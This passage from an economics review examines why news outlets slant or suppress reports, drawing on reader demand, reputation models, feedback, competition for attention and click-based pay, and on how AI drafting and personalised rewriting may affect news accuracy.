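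The model also assumes that readers' beliefs stay fixed, so it can't show whether years of agreeable news would harden their opinions. Outlets in the model only omit facts, so it doesn't cover invented quotations or wrong statistics, which were common in the AI-generated articles that Russell and colleagues checked.

### Whether readers want confirmation

All of this depends on φ being greater than zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested this on US daily newspapers. They measured slant by how closely a newspaper's language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, then estimated how much readers cared about slant and which slant would have earned each newspaper the most. Readers clearly preferred like-minded newspapers, and newspapers responded to that preference. Reader tastes explained about 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity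 explained far less. This is good evidence that slant follows demand more than ownership, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

Italian viewers behaved similarly after the 2001 election, when public television moved to the right. Durante and Knight, whose work Capozza and colleagues describe, found that right-leaning viewers watched more of it, and some left-leaning viewers switched to a public channel that the left still controlled.

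Neither study can show why people choose like-minded news. They may enjoy agreement, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. Or they may want only accuracy and trust outlets that agree with them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) argues that this trust would give outlets a reason to slant their news to improve their reputations. The difference matters for policy because readers who care about accuracy would reward an outlet that proved it was reliable, while readers who want agreement might not.

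Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, designed an experiment to separate the two motives. A report by the Congressional Budget Office, the US Congress's nonpartisan forecaster, had estimated that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty, which suited Democrats, and eliminate 1.4 million jobs, which suited Republicans. The Boston Herald had published one article that gave both figures and another that gave only the job losses. The researchers told half of their participants about the balanced article and half about the one-sided one, then offered everyone a free weekly newsletter of Boston Herald stories. A parallel experiment used two articles about the office's report on a Republican healthcare plan, one of which left out the figure that suited Republicans. About 5,000 Americans who had voted for Biden or Trump took part.

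| Voters | Side that the omission favoured | Sign-ups after the balanced article | Change after the one-sided article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Republicans | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden | Democrats | 18.9% | −2.6 points (not statistically significant) |
| Trump | Democrats | 19.1% | −5.2 points |
| Trump | Republicans | 16.2% | +0.5 points (not statistically significant) |

People were put off by slant against their side and roughly tolerated slant toward it, as readers who care about both accuracy and agreement would. If they cared only about accuracy, every omission should have put them off, and if they cared only about agreement, omissions that favoured their side should have attracted them. Chopra and colleagues estimated a relative weight on accuracy of 0.41, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the two motives may well count equally. Among Biden voters, demand from those without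 a college degree came almost entirely from agreement, while graduates weighed the two about evenly. Trump voters showed a similar pattern.

These weights measure responses to how accurate and how friendly people thought the newsletter was, so they are not estimates of χ and φ. Trump voters rated the newsletter only slightly less accurate after it left out a figure that suited Democrats, so some apparent tolerance of friendly slant may be a failure to see it as slant. The participants also knew exactly what the newspaper had left out, which readers rarely do.

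Capozza and colleagues report that adding a fact-checking service to a news source made people think it was more accurate but hardly raised demand among those who already shared the source's politics. They also describe an experiment in which viewers of all political leanings chose opinion programmes over straight news even when they could earn money by learning the facts.

### What people choose when AI offers both

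Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, come closest to testing personalised slant directly. They built an app that used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to rewrite Associated Press articles. Users could move sliders to make all the articles more entertaining, simpler, more positive or more negative. One randomly chosen group could also choose a liberal or conservative version. Another could instead choose a "Facts Only" version, which removed opinions and judgements. Everyone started with a neutral summary called "Regular". For ten days, users earned $1 for each day they read at least three articles, whichever version they chose.

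Readers who could choose political versions spent 37% of their reading time on the Regular version. Democrats in this group spent 24% of their time on the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25% on the conservative one. Hardly anyone read the other side's version to see both perspectives. Readers who could choose Facts Only spent 46% of their time on it and 18% on the Regular version. Democrats and Republicans used Facts Only about equally.

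Facts Only was the most popular rewrite, and the politically aligned versions were much less popular. But no user could choose between the two, because they were offered to different groups, so the figures don't show what a committed partisan would pick if offered both. The sample may also have affected the results, because the users were willing to download an AI news app and 88% had at least some college education, the group that put more weight on accuracy in the newsletter experiment. Someone who chooses a button marked "Facts Only" may still reject a particular unwelcome fact.

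The political versions were also mild. Chopra and colleagues told the software not to omit or invent facts, and checked about 59,000 article versions against one another. Roughly 96% of the main facts in the Regular summaries survived rewriting. A liberal version might report that inflation was well down from its peak and a conservative one that it was still above target. When other people compared a political version with the Regular one, about 70% could tell which way it leaned, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, outlets slant by leaving out facts, which this app was designed not to do. The experiment therefore tested the demand for slanted wording, but did not show how many people would want a version that dropped the inconvenient facts.

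Together, the two experiments suggest that φ varies widely between people. A sizeable minority wants agreement and will use a tool that provides it, while many others prefer plain reports when offered them. In the model, an outlet that knew each reader's φ would send slanted versions to some readers and straight ones to the rest. For readers with φ close to zero, a cheap personalized version would be more accurate than a partisan outlet's single article for all readers.

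The outlet has to find out which readers want which kind of news, and the app experiment shows how easily it could get this wrong. Chopra and colleagues gave each user in a third group one fixed version, with no label or sliders. After the payments stopped, those given the negative version spent about as much time on it as others spent on the Regular one. Users who could choose spent about 1% of their time on the negative version. An outlet that inferred tastes from reading time would have seen no reason to avoid negative news, although the people who got it were less satisfied than those who could choose.

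Habits can also hide preferences. In a Facebook field experiment by Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, users followed pages that were more extreme and less reliable than the sources they said they wanted. When the researchers asked them to choose again, what they read became less slanted and stayed that way. This is a reason to take people's stated preference for accuracy seriously, though they may also give more respectable answers when a researcher asks.

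The app experiment gives some idea of whether serving these preferences would pay. In a separate test with 5,005 people, the option to customise raised the download rate from 6.8% to 9.6%, with little difference between offering political versions and offering Facts Only. Users with Facts Only were also more satisfied with their news, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But once the payments ended, people who could customise spent no more time in the app than people who couldn't, so an outlet that sells advertising by reading time would have earned nothing more from them. A subscription outlet might gain if satisfied readers renewed more often, but the app was free, so the experiment couldn't measure that.

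## Reputation when readers cannot check the facts

An outlet can have a reason to slant its news even if none of its readers enjoys having their beliefs confirmed. Readers who want only the truth but can't check a report judge the outlet partly by how likely the report seems to them. An outlet that wants to look reliable may therefore hold back a true story because its readers would find it hard to believe.

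Gentzkow and Shapiro model this problem in *Media Bias and Reputation*. Their example is a newspaper that reports the discovery of cold fusion, a supposed way of releasing nuclear energy at room temperature. The report could be true, but a newspaper with poor sources is more likely to print such a story than one with good sources, so a sensible reader will trust the newspaper less afterwards. Editors who foresee this may drop the story even if they believe it.

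People seem to trust sources more when those sources match their own views. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the results agreed with what they already believed. In a 2002 Pew survey, nearly 30% of conservatives but fewer than 15% of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. For National Public Radio, the figures were below 20% of conservatives and above 35% of liberals. This doesn't prove that people reason as they do in the model, since readers who enjoy having their views confirmed might give the same answers.

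### A report that fits expectations

Suppose a city has built a tram line, and readers think there is a 60% chance that it stayed within budget. An outlet is equally likely to be perfect, meaning it always knows and reports the truth, or imperfect, meaning its reporters reach the right conclusion 70% of the time. The outlet knows which type it is, but readers don't.

If readers expect honest reports, they can work out how often each kind of outlet would report that the line kept to its budget. A perfect outlet would do so 60% of the time. An imperfect one would do so when the line kept to its budget and the reporters got it right, or when it overspent and they got it wrong:

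0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

After reading that the line kept to its budget, readers therefore put the chance that the outlet is perfect at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.54), or 53%. After reading that the line overspent, they put that chance at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.46), or 47%. The outlet gains three points of reputation for the expected report and loses three for the surprising one, even though readers don't care which is true. Their reasoning is correct, because mistakes contradict the more likely answer more often than the less likely one.

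If the truth never comes out, an imperfect outlet whose reporters have found that the line went over budget will look better by reporting that the line stayed within budget.

### How much feedback makes honesty pay

Readers later learn the truth with probability q, and this feedback makes suppression risky. In the model, a perfect outlet is never wrong, so an outlet caught in an error loses its whole reputation. If the report proves right, readers put the chance that the outlet is perfect at 1/(1 + 0.7), or 59%.

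The imperfect outlet has to weigh how far to trust its own reporters. If it began with the same expectation as its readers, the chance that the overspend is real is

(0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.28/0.46 = 61%.

If the truth always comes out, multiplying by the 59% gives the reputation the newsroom can expect from an honest report. Multiplying by 39%, the chance that the line kept to its budget, gives the reputation it can expect from suppressing the finding.

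| | Expected reputation if it reports the overspend | Expected reputation if it suppresses the overspend | Advantage of suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth never comes out | 46.5% | 52.6% | +6.1 points |
| Truth always comes out | 35.8% | 23.0% | −12.8 points |

The outlet does equally well with honesty or suppression when 6.1 × (1 − q) = 12.8 × q, so q = 6.1/18.9, or about 32%. Above that level, it does better by printing what its reporters found.

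Below it, the outlet suppresses only some of its surprising findings. If imperfect outlets never reported an overspend, any outlet that did would look perfect, so imperfect outlets would all want to report one. Suppression settles at the rate that makes both reports equally good for the outlet's reputation. Without feedback, imperfect outlets must then report "on budget" as often as perfect ones do. If they suppress a share s of their overspend findings, 0.54 + 0.46s = 0.6, so s is 13%.

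Suppressing 13% of overspend findings lowers the outlet's share of correct reports only from 70% to 68.7%, because many of the suppressed findings were wrong. But accuracy suffers only on the news that readers least expect. When the line has overspent, the chance that an imperfect outlet reports it falls from 70% to 61%. The outlet also suppresses more when readers are more confident that the line kept to its budget. If they had been 69% sure, it would have suppressed 27% of its overspend findings.

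### When the draft is less reliable

AI drafting with light checking could make an outlet's own findings less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that an imperfect outlet is right 62% of the time instead of 70%. If the truth never comes out, the reputation penalty for a surprising report rises slightly, to 7.7 points. If the truth always comes out, the reward for honesty falls much more, from 12.8 points to 2.6, because a reported overspend has only a 52% chance of being real. The outlet can hardly tell which report will prove right, so it has little reason not to print the one readers will believe. Honesty is the better choice only if the truth comes out more than 7.7/(7.7 + 2.6), or about 75%, of the time.

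Much of this jump comes from assuming that the outlet shares its readers' expectations. An editor who started with no opinion about the tram line would put the chance of an overspend at 62% after the same finding, and the required feedback would be about 34%, compared with 21% if the reporters were right 70% of the time. A newsroom whose staff have their own knowledge of the subject therefore needs less outside pressure to print a surprising finding.

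The table gives the share of surprising findings that the imperfect outlet suppresses if it does share its readers' expectations.

| Feedback (q) | Findings right 70% of the time | Findings right 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 16% |
| 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 50% | 0% | 8% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

The fall in reliability from 70% to 62% reduces average accuracy far more than the extra suppression does. The two problems need different remedies. Better checking of drafts would help with both, but feedback alone can't correct a bad draft.

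These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that only two reports are possible, all readers have the same expectation, and the outlet's future income rises in proportion to its reputation. Gentzkow and Shapiro allow other links between reputation and income, and find that once feedback is possible, a more reliable outlet doesn't always slant less. In general, they can show only that slant disappears as an outlet's information becomes nearly perfect. Their model also leaves out the cost of checking, so it describes what an outlet does with a finding, but not whether it pays for a better one.

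Readers and outlets could both gain if outlets could commit to honest reporting. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that when few outlets are perfect, a rule forcing an outlet to print its findings would leave readers no worse off and raise the outlet's profit, since people would pay more for more useful news. An outlet cannot get the same result just by promising honesty, because a slanting outlet would make the same promise.

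### Topics with fast feedback and slow feedback

A newspaper that reports the wrong score of a football match will hear about it within minutes, because thousands of people saw the match. A report that a distant army shelled a village is much harder to check. Few readers know anyone there, both sides have reasons to lie, and the evidence may emerge years later, if at all. An investigation based on leaked documents is also hard to check, because the people who could confirm it are often the people it accuses.

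Weather forecasting is the extreme case of fast feedback. Studies by Murphy and Winkler, which Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, found that when American forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time. Weather is a poor comparison for politics, however, because people plan their day around a forecast and suffer if it is wrong.

Gentzkow and Shapiro studied sport, where readers have strong feelings but usually little at stake. They examined New York Times sports editors' picks for American football games between 1994 and 2000, allowing for the betting odds. If newspapers simply pleased their readers, the editors should have favoured the two New York teams. The editors picked the Giants more often than the average team but the Jets less often, which suggests no general favouritism. Boston Globe writers favoured the local Patriots more than the average team, but they favoured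 at least one other team more.

Financial analysts are a more useful comparison because the amount of feedback varies within one kind of forecast. Their forecasts of company profits tend to be too optimistic, and several studies find that the bias shrinks as the announcement date approaches. The bias is also larger for companies with erratic profits, where an error is harder to blame on the analyst. One of the researchers, Terence Lim, attributed the optimism to analysts' wish to stay on good terms with the companies, so reputation is only one possible explanation.

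All of this evidence is about predictions that soon prove right or wrong. It supports the claim that slant is small where feedback is strong. The claim that slant is large where feedback is weak is harder to test, since researchers can't easily measure distortion when nobody knows the truth.

Russell and colleagues found that newspapers use AI most in weather coverage, where readers can soon see whether a forecast was right. Newspapers also use it in health articles, and a reader who follows poor diet advice may never trace the harm back to the article.

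### Independent rivals

Another outlet can supply the feedback that events don't. Gentzkow and Shapiro extend their model so that one outlet publishes a story first and its rivals then find out the truth and publish it. If a reader has a probability m of learning the truth in some other way and a probability r of reading a rival's account, total feedback is

q = m + (1 − m) × r.

Suppose m is 10% and r is 30%. Feedback is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%, which is enough to make an honest report of the tram overspend worthwhile when reporters are right 70% of the time. If they are right only 62% of the time, 72% of readers would have to see a rival's account, which is hard to achieve when many people use only one outlet.

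Rivals are honest in this model because they have reputations of their own and know the truth for certain. But if readers judge outlets with the same owner as a group, exposing an error in one harms them all, so each confirms what the first one published. Adding more outlets under the same owner then gives readers no new feedback. When a newspaper chain prints the same AI draft under ten titles, readers have no more evidence that it is accurate than if one title had printed it.

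In September 2004, CBS News broadcast documents about President Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard, and it later apologised when it emerged that they might be forgeries. Jesse Shapiro told Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* that the response might never have come if CBS had owned everything.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also compared 74 local television stations in 58 American markets during the month before the 2000 presidential election, counting the seconds of speaking time each station gave to Bush and to Gore. They measured imbalance as the square of the difference between Bush's share of that time and one half. A market's average imbalance was about 0.006 lower for each additional station with local news. A drop of that size would, for example, take a market from a split of about 62 to 38 to one of about 59 to 41.

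The result holds after controlling for region, population and income. But equal time is a weak measure of accuracy, since a candidate who visits a city deserves more coverage there that week. The comparison is also across cities, which may differ in other ways that affect how stations cover elections.

Rival outlets help readers judge whether a story is accurate only if they check it themselves. Capozza and colleagues cite a study by Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, which found that less than a third of French online news content in 2013 was original reporting. Readers who find the same claim on five sites may take it as confirmation even if four of the sites copied it from the fifth.

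### Readers with different expectations

A mixed audience can also lead an outlet to report honestly. Suppose half the readers expect the tram line to have kept to its budget and half expect an overspend. Whichever it reports, the outlet gains as much reputation with one half as it loses with the other, so neither report has an advantage without feedback. Any feedback makes honest reporting the better choice. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that an outlet with equal numbers of each kind of reader must report honestly.

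The model also allows a divided market, in which each outlet serves one side and slants its reports toward that side. If feedback is weak, the division can last, because each group correctly finds its own side's outlet more useful.

Cheap rewriting could weaken the discipline that a mixed audience imposes on an outlet, a possibility the 2005 paper doesn't consider. An outlet that can send each group its own version no longer has to disappoint half its readers. The readers of each version share an expectation, as in the tram example, so the outlet has the same reason to suppress surprises. Readers might discover the practice by comparing versions, but until they do, tailored news can drift toward what they expect even if none of them enjoys having their expectations confirmed.

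### How well readers can tell true news from false

Readers' own knowledge can partly substitute for feedback. *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (Angelucci and Prat, 2024) gives the most careful estimate of that knowledge for major political news. Each month, a panel of journalists chose the three most important stories about the US federal government. Participants had 60 seconds to pick these out from a list that also included three false stories, and earned $1 if they got all three right. The false stories were either invented separately or taken from rumours that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. They were not altered versions of the true stories.

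The researchers estimated from the answers that 82% of people would pick a typical true story over a typical false one. About half as many, 47%, would be confident enough to give the true story odds of at least nine to one, and 3% would give those odds to the false one. At odds of at least three to one, the figures are 66% and 8%.

This is encouraging for large events, such as the Senate's acquittal of President Trump, which was hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence on whether a reader would notice a wrong figure in the twelfth paragraph of an article about a real event.

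Readers' chance of picking the true story also fell by two to three percentage points with each month that passed, so a correction that arrives after three months may reach readers who no longer remember the original report or which outlet published it. Readers were only about two points more likely to pick a true story if it flattered their party, while age, education, income, sex and ethnicity together made a difference of 18 points. Outlets that serve less informed readers may therefore face weaker feedback, whatever their politics. Agreement about facts doesn't settle arguments about slant. Angelucci told the American Economic Association that people who agree on what is true "draw completely different conclusions from that".

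A much larger set of experiments produced similar results. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news. They were somewhat better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones, so their more common mistake was doubting true news. A smaller review of 31 US studies, described in the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?*, found that older adults, Democrats and people with stronger analytical skills were better at telling true news from false.

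The most relevant result for reputation is that participants in the studies Pfänder and Altay combined were much more sceptical of stories that didn't suit their political side, though they told true from false equally well whether or not a story suited it. An outlet that prints an unwelcome truth therefore loses credibility, as the model predicts. The experiments can't show how long the loss lasts, because participants mostly rated isolated headlines. Fact-checkers had also already examined the false items, and they may pick the more blatant ones.

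Knowing a subject doesn't always help readers spot false news about it. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) compared South Africans with people from other countries on news about South Africa. The South Africans were very good at recognising true stories but worse than the others at spotting false ones written by AI, largely because they were more trusting. They relied on what they knew about the country, whereas the others paid more attention to the writing. The findings are preliminary, but under the reputation model, readers would be expected to believe a false story that fits their local knowledge.

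If the truth never comes out, readers can still compare an outlet's reports with their own reasoning over many years. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows that this comparison can badly mislead them. Suppose a reader's own conclusions about public affairs have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth, and therefore with the reports of a perfect source. If a slight political bias also gives those conclusions a correlation of 0.05 with the party line, a source that only repeats the party line will look half as accurate as the perfect one, even though it has no information.

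The reader in the model makes only one mistake, which is to believe that their own reasoning is unbiased. Because that reasoning is such a weak guide to the truth, a small bias in it has a large effect on whom they trust. Seeing a wide range of sources may not fix this, and in one version of the model competition makes outlets more biased. This weakens the case for relying on competition to keep news accurate. More outlets improve accuracy if they bring facts that settle the question, but may not if they only add claims for readers to judge by instinct.

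### Whether AI raises or lowers feedback

AI could improve feedback on accuracy by making reports easier to check. A model can compare twenty accounts of the same event in seconds, list where they disagree and look for the original document. A rival outlet can use software to transcribe a public meeting it could never have afforded to send a reporter to, then find that another outlet misquoted the mayor. These checks work best when the evidence is public, and do little for reports based on confidential sources, where feedback was already weak.

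Automatic checkers also make mistakes. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), an AI system labeled 55 captioned news pictures as real or fake and got six wrong, or 11%. If a checker of articles had the same error rate in both directions and 5% of articles were false, then out of 1,000 articles it would correctly flag about 45 and wrongly flag about 104, so roughly seven warnings in ten would be mistaken. Newer systems may do much better, and a checker that points to evidence is more useful than one that only gives a verdict. But if readers saw many false warnings, they would learn to ignore the correct ones. In the same study, talking to the AI made people less likely to believe false items but didn't lastingly improve their ability to judge news on their own.

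AI could also reduce feedback by producing more reports than anyone can check. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, analyses this problem for academic papers, which readers may ignore, check, or trust because of the author's reputation. Suppose that using a correct paper gains a reader 1, using a wrong one loses 2, and the attention needed for a check is worth 0.3. Readers then ignore authors with less than a 30% chance of being right, check those between 30% and 85%, and trust the rest. As AI makes papers easier to write, attention becomes scarcer and therefore more valuable. If the attention needed for a check is worth 0.6, readers check only authors between 60% and 70%, trust those above that range and ignore those below it.

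If news works the same way, established outlets would face fewer checks and could suppress surprising news or publish careless drafts with less risk. New outlets would find it harder to earn a reputation, because nobody would check them closely enough to see that they were good.

In Kuhle's model, readers check more authors instead if the attention needed for a check falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing. If an article once cost $200 to draft and now costs $2, the cost of a $60 check would have to fall below 60 cents for this to happen. It would not have to fall as far for original reporting, because the cost of finding the facts has fallen much less than the cost of writing them up. The example is probably most accurate for routine articles that repackage what others have published.

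Comparing reports works only if their errors are independent. Kuhle considers a summary that gives the majority answer from a large body of papers. If careful authors are right 80% of the time and the others all copy one AI, the summary stays reliable until the copied share reaches 37.5%. Beyond that, the majority is wrong whenever the AI is wrong. American newspapers seem to be well below this level, since Russell and colleagues found signs of AI in about 9% of articles, and many of those were unrelated. But the share could be much higher for a particular story, especially one that many sites rewrite from the same source. Using different models may not solve the problem. Kuhle cites evidence that large models often make the same errors even when different companies built them.

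Readers also cannot easily pick out the AI-written articles that deserve a closer look. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked participants to rate whether a person or a machine had written news texts, and found no reliable difference between the ratings of human and machine texts. About 98% of the texts came from machines, so the comparison rests on few human examples. The models were also older, and newer ones are unlikely to be easier to spot. Participants improved over their first 15 to 20 texts but got worse after about 30, when they increasingly called everything fake. This decline is a tentative finding, because the study collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and few of them can have rated 30 texts. If it holds, readers who see many articles may become too tired to tell good outlets from bad ones, and an honest outlet would then gain little from being accurate.

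## Competition for attention when articles are cheap

When AI makes articles cheap to produce, new sites can open without a newsroom and existing outlets can publish more, but readers have no more time for news than before. More outlets can mean more rivals to expose a mistake, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. However, each outlet also gets less attention, which makes it harder to recover the cost of careful work.

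### New outlets and thinner attention

Chen and Suen (2023), in *Competition for Attention and News Quality*, try to explain why the number of news outlets has grown while news quality has declined. In their model, new outlets add to what the industry can tell readers, so readers shift some of their attention away from existing outlets. Those outlets then have less reason to invest in quality, and as their quality falls they lose still more attention.

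Reporting costs the same however many people read it, so an outlet that spends a lot on it suffers most from losing readers. Suppose better reporting would cost an outlet $500 a day and raise its daily advertising income by one cent per reader. With 80,000 readers it brings in $800, so the outlet pays for it. If new sites take half of those readers, it brings in $400 and the outlet drops it. Some of the remaining readers notice and leave, and then the next improvement no longer covers its cost either.

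Chen and Suen also find that news quality falls when following the news takes less effort, although the market then has room for more outlets. AI reading aids that help people get through the news faster could have this effect, so they may not reverse the harm that AI writing does to quality.

Some journalism is useful only to readers who give it a long stretch of attention. Capozza and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Akerlof, Carvalho, Holden and MacMillan in which firms invest in grabbing attention and each new entrant scatters it further. Shallow content can then crowd out deep content, and the public can end up worse off as the cost of entry falls. Suppose a reader has 30 minutes a day for news, and an investigation is useful only to someone who spends 20 minutes on it. Eight one-minute alerts leave the reader 22 minutes, which is enough. Fifteen leave only 15 minutes, so the investigation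 is no longer useful to that reader, even though its quality hasn't changed.

This outcome is possible but not inevitable. In *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) find that it depends largely on readers. In their model, providers earn the same for every view and decide whether to pay for high quality, while readers decide whether to search for good items or take whatever comes. If searching isn't worth the effort to readers, nobody searches, high-quality items get no more views than low-quality ones, and providers stop producing them.

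Suppose 100,000 readers each have time for ten articles a day, however many exist, rather than for a fixed share of all articles. Each view earns one cent, and careful work adds $250 to the cost of an article, so a careful article needs 25,000 extra views to cover that cost. If every reader searches for careful work, their million daily views can cover the added cost of 40 careful articles, whether the market contains 200 articles or 20,000.

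The 40 are hard to find because searching 20,000 articles takes more effort than searching 200, and if readers give up, all 40 lose their audience. Chujyo and colleagues also find that when views earn little relative to the cost of careful work, such work survives only if there are enough careful providers or choosy readers from the start. A trusted newspaper may therefore survive a flood of cheap articles, but a city that has already lost its newspaper may struggle to support a new one.

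### Being first or being right

On 18 April 2013, three days after the Boston Marathon bombing, the New York Post put a photograph of two men on its front page and reported that federal agents were looking for them. Both were innocent, and they later sued. *The Newsroom Dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2023) uses the case to introduce a model of the choice between publishing at once and doing more research.

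In the model, two outlets have early information about the same story, and that information is probably right. Each can publish immediately or, if it is capable of research, investigate until it knows the truth. Only some outlets are capable of research, and its cost varies from story to story. The first to publish earns a scoop value, such as advertising income from people who come for the news. Readers later learn the truth and revise their beliefs about which outlets can do research. They know which outlet published first, but not how long either spent on the story.

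Suppose half of all outlets are capable of research, early information is right 70% of the time, and readers expect a capable outlet to research one story in five. Each percentage point of reputation is worth $100 in future income. An outlet that has the story to itself gains only about 2.3 points by researching it, or $230, because readers can't tell a researched story from a lucky guess. If there is a rival, an outlet that publishes second shows that it held back to do research, and its reputation rises to 100%. Allowing for the chance that the rival also waits, research is worth almost 50 points, or about $5,000.

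When an outlet has a rival, waiting to publish also costs it half the scoop value on average, if outlets that publish together split that value. With a scoop worth $4,000, research is profitable if it costs less than about $3,000. With a scoop worth $12,000, research is unprofitable even if it is free. Competition therefore encourages research on stories that can wait and discourages it on urgent ones. Pant and Trombetta expect accuracy to suffer most in breaking news, such as reports of terrorist attacks, and to improve in investigations such as those of sexual abuse in Hollywood.

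Their second result, which bears more directly on AI, is that readers give an outlet less credit for a correct story when early information improves, since the outlet could have been right without research. The internet improved the early information that reporters can gather in an hour, but did little to cut the cost of interviews or of winning a source's trust. Much the same is true of software that transcribes meetings and searches documents. If early information in the example were right 90% of the time, the outlet with the story to itself would gain about $60 from research instead of $230.

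Better early information can make published news less accurate if it leads outlets to do less research. Suppose an outlet researches a fifth of its stories and gets all of those right, along with 70% of the others, so that 76% are right overall. If new tools raise the 70% to 74% and the outlet stops doing research, its overall accuracy falls to 74%. If the tools raised the 70% above 76%, overall accuracy would rise even without research. If AI drafting makes early versions less reliable, as the errors that Russell and colleagues found suggest it might, research would earn an outlet more credit.

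Sources can take advantage of the pressure to publish. A politician who wants a rumour in print before anyone checks it can give it to several outlets, so that each is afraid of losing the scoop. But if the story isn't urgent, having a rival gives each outlet a reason to hold back and look careful. Pant and Trombetta find that the politician may then do better by giving the rumour to only one outlet.

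Economists disagree about whether competition can encourage patience. In work by Shahanaghi, which Pant and Trombetta discuss, the fear of being beaten to a story strengthens an existing incentive to misreport. Pant and Trombetta's more hopeful result depends on readers knowing who published first. People who followed two newspapers closely might know, but people who see a story in a social media feed probably don't, since the feed may show the second report above the first.

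### Readers who choose one outlet

Competition also works differently when readers use only one outlet, because they have no second report to compare with the first. *Media market structure and confirmatory news* (Panova, 2026) cites data on Italian daily newspapers between 1992 and 2006. The share of a newspaper's readers who read no other ranged from 25% to 62% across newspapers.

Panova's model resembles the tram example, except that the outlet doesn't know whether it is perfect or imperfect, and readers decide after each report whether to use one outlet, both or neither next time. The table uses Panova's formulas to show the lowest level of feedback at which outlets report surprising findings honestly, assuming imperfect outlets are right 75% of the time.

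| Readers' confidence that the tram line kept to its budget | One outlet in the market | Two outlets in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 45% |
| 85% | 90% | 71% |

When readers are 80% sure of what they expect to hear, they are unsure enough to keep using the only outlet after a surprising report, so it can report honestly without losing them. With two outlets, readers who see conflicting reports and never learn the truth drop the outlet that surprised them, which gives each outlet a reason to report what readers expect.

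When readers are 85% sure of the answer, a single outlet would lose them after a surprising report that nobody confirmed. A second outlet helps because it may report the same surprise, in which case readers keep both. Competition therefore improves honesty when readers are fairly sure of the answer and weakens it when they are less sure. Above about 87% in this example, the second outlet makes no difference.

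Readers in this model drop an outlet because it seems less competent, not out of habit or lack of time. Panova also studies only two outlets, whereas cheap entry could produce hundreds. Still, the result suggests that new outlets may not always keep old ones honest. A new outlet helps if readers add it to what they already read, but it can do harm if they switch to it whenever another outlet surprises them.

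### What payment by the click does

An outlet that advertisers pay by the click can pay its writers the same way. In *Incentivizing Engagement*, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) tested this with a Kenyan news site for five months from September 2017, around a disputed presidential election. They randomly assigned 72 freelance writers to keep their usual 100 shillings (about $0.96) per article and 74 to be paid by the click. The second group earned nothing for an article with fewer than 400 views, about 100 shillings at 800 views and a little more for each view after that.

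Paying writers by the click added about 3,900 views to the average article, compared with an average of 1,300 views for articles in the other group. The writers' total daily views rose by 107%, although they published 74% fewer articles. The share of their articles about politics rose by 33 percentage points, the share about local matters fell by 19, and the tone became more negative. Editors, who didn't know which contract each writer had, gave each article a single score for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, and these scores didn't change. Writers spent about eight minutes longer on each article, but this evidence suggests they used the extra time to attract readers rather than to improve their reporting.

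The fall in output under click payments came mainly from writers who disliked risk, and each article took them more than half an hour. Based on the site's past figures, 27% of articles would have earned nothing under the new contract. A writer who can get a draft in two minutes loses little time when an article earns nothing, so the same contract might now increase output.

Capozza and colleagues describe two other experiments on how incentives to attract attention affect the information readers get. Serra-Garcia asked American freelance professionals to summarise scientific studies. Those whose pay depended on attention wrote summaries that got more clicks but contained less information. In Germany, Lara Marie Berger found that journalists with such incentives wrote more negative and emotional headlines, and that readers paid more attention to these headlines but learned less.

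Berger's (2024) registered plan for *How digital media markets amplify news sentiment* describes the German experiment. One group of journalists is paid a flat fee, another per click and a third per newsletter subscription that a headline brings in. They write headlines and also choose from menus, some of which ChatGPT wrote. A representative sample of Germans then sees the headlines and answers factual questions. Berger expected subscription payments, like click payments, to favour emotional headlines, since people can also sign up for a newsletter on impulse.

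Negative headlines attract some readers and put off others. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* describes experiments in which people looking for credible news took negative wording as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, while people reading for enjoyment could find the same wording more appealing. An outlet that sees only total clicks can't tell the two groups apart and will write for whichever is larger.

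### Language models tuned to attract readers

In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to score 13,508 New York Times articles, published between January 2019 and May 2021, on how engaging and how politically polarizing they were. They checked the scores against human ratings of about 1,000 articles. The more engaging articles were also more polarizing, even among articles on similar topics.

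The researchers then asked the model to make the articles more engaging. The new versions were more polarizing on average, although the researchers had not asked for a political effect, and the largest gains in engagement came with the largest increases in polarization. The result was similar when they trained a smaller model, Meta's Llama-3-8b, on pairs of texts to favour the more engaging one.

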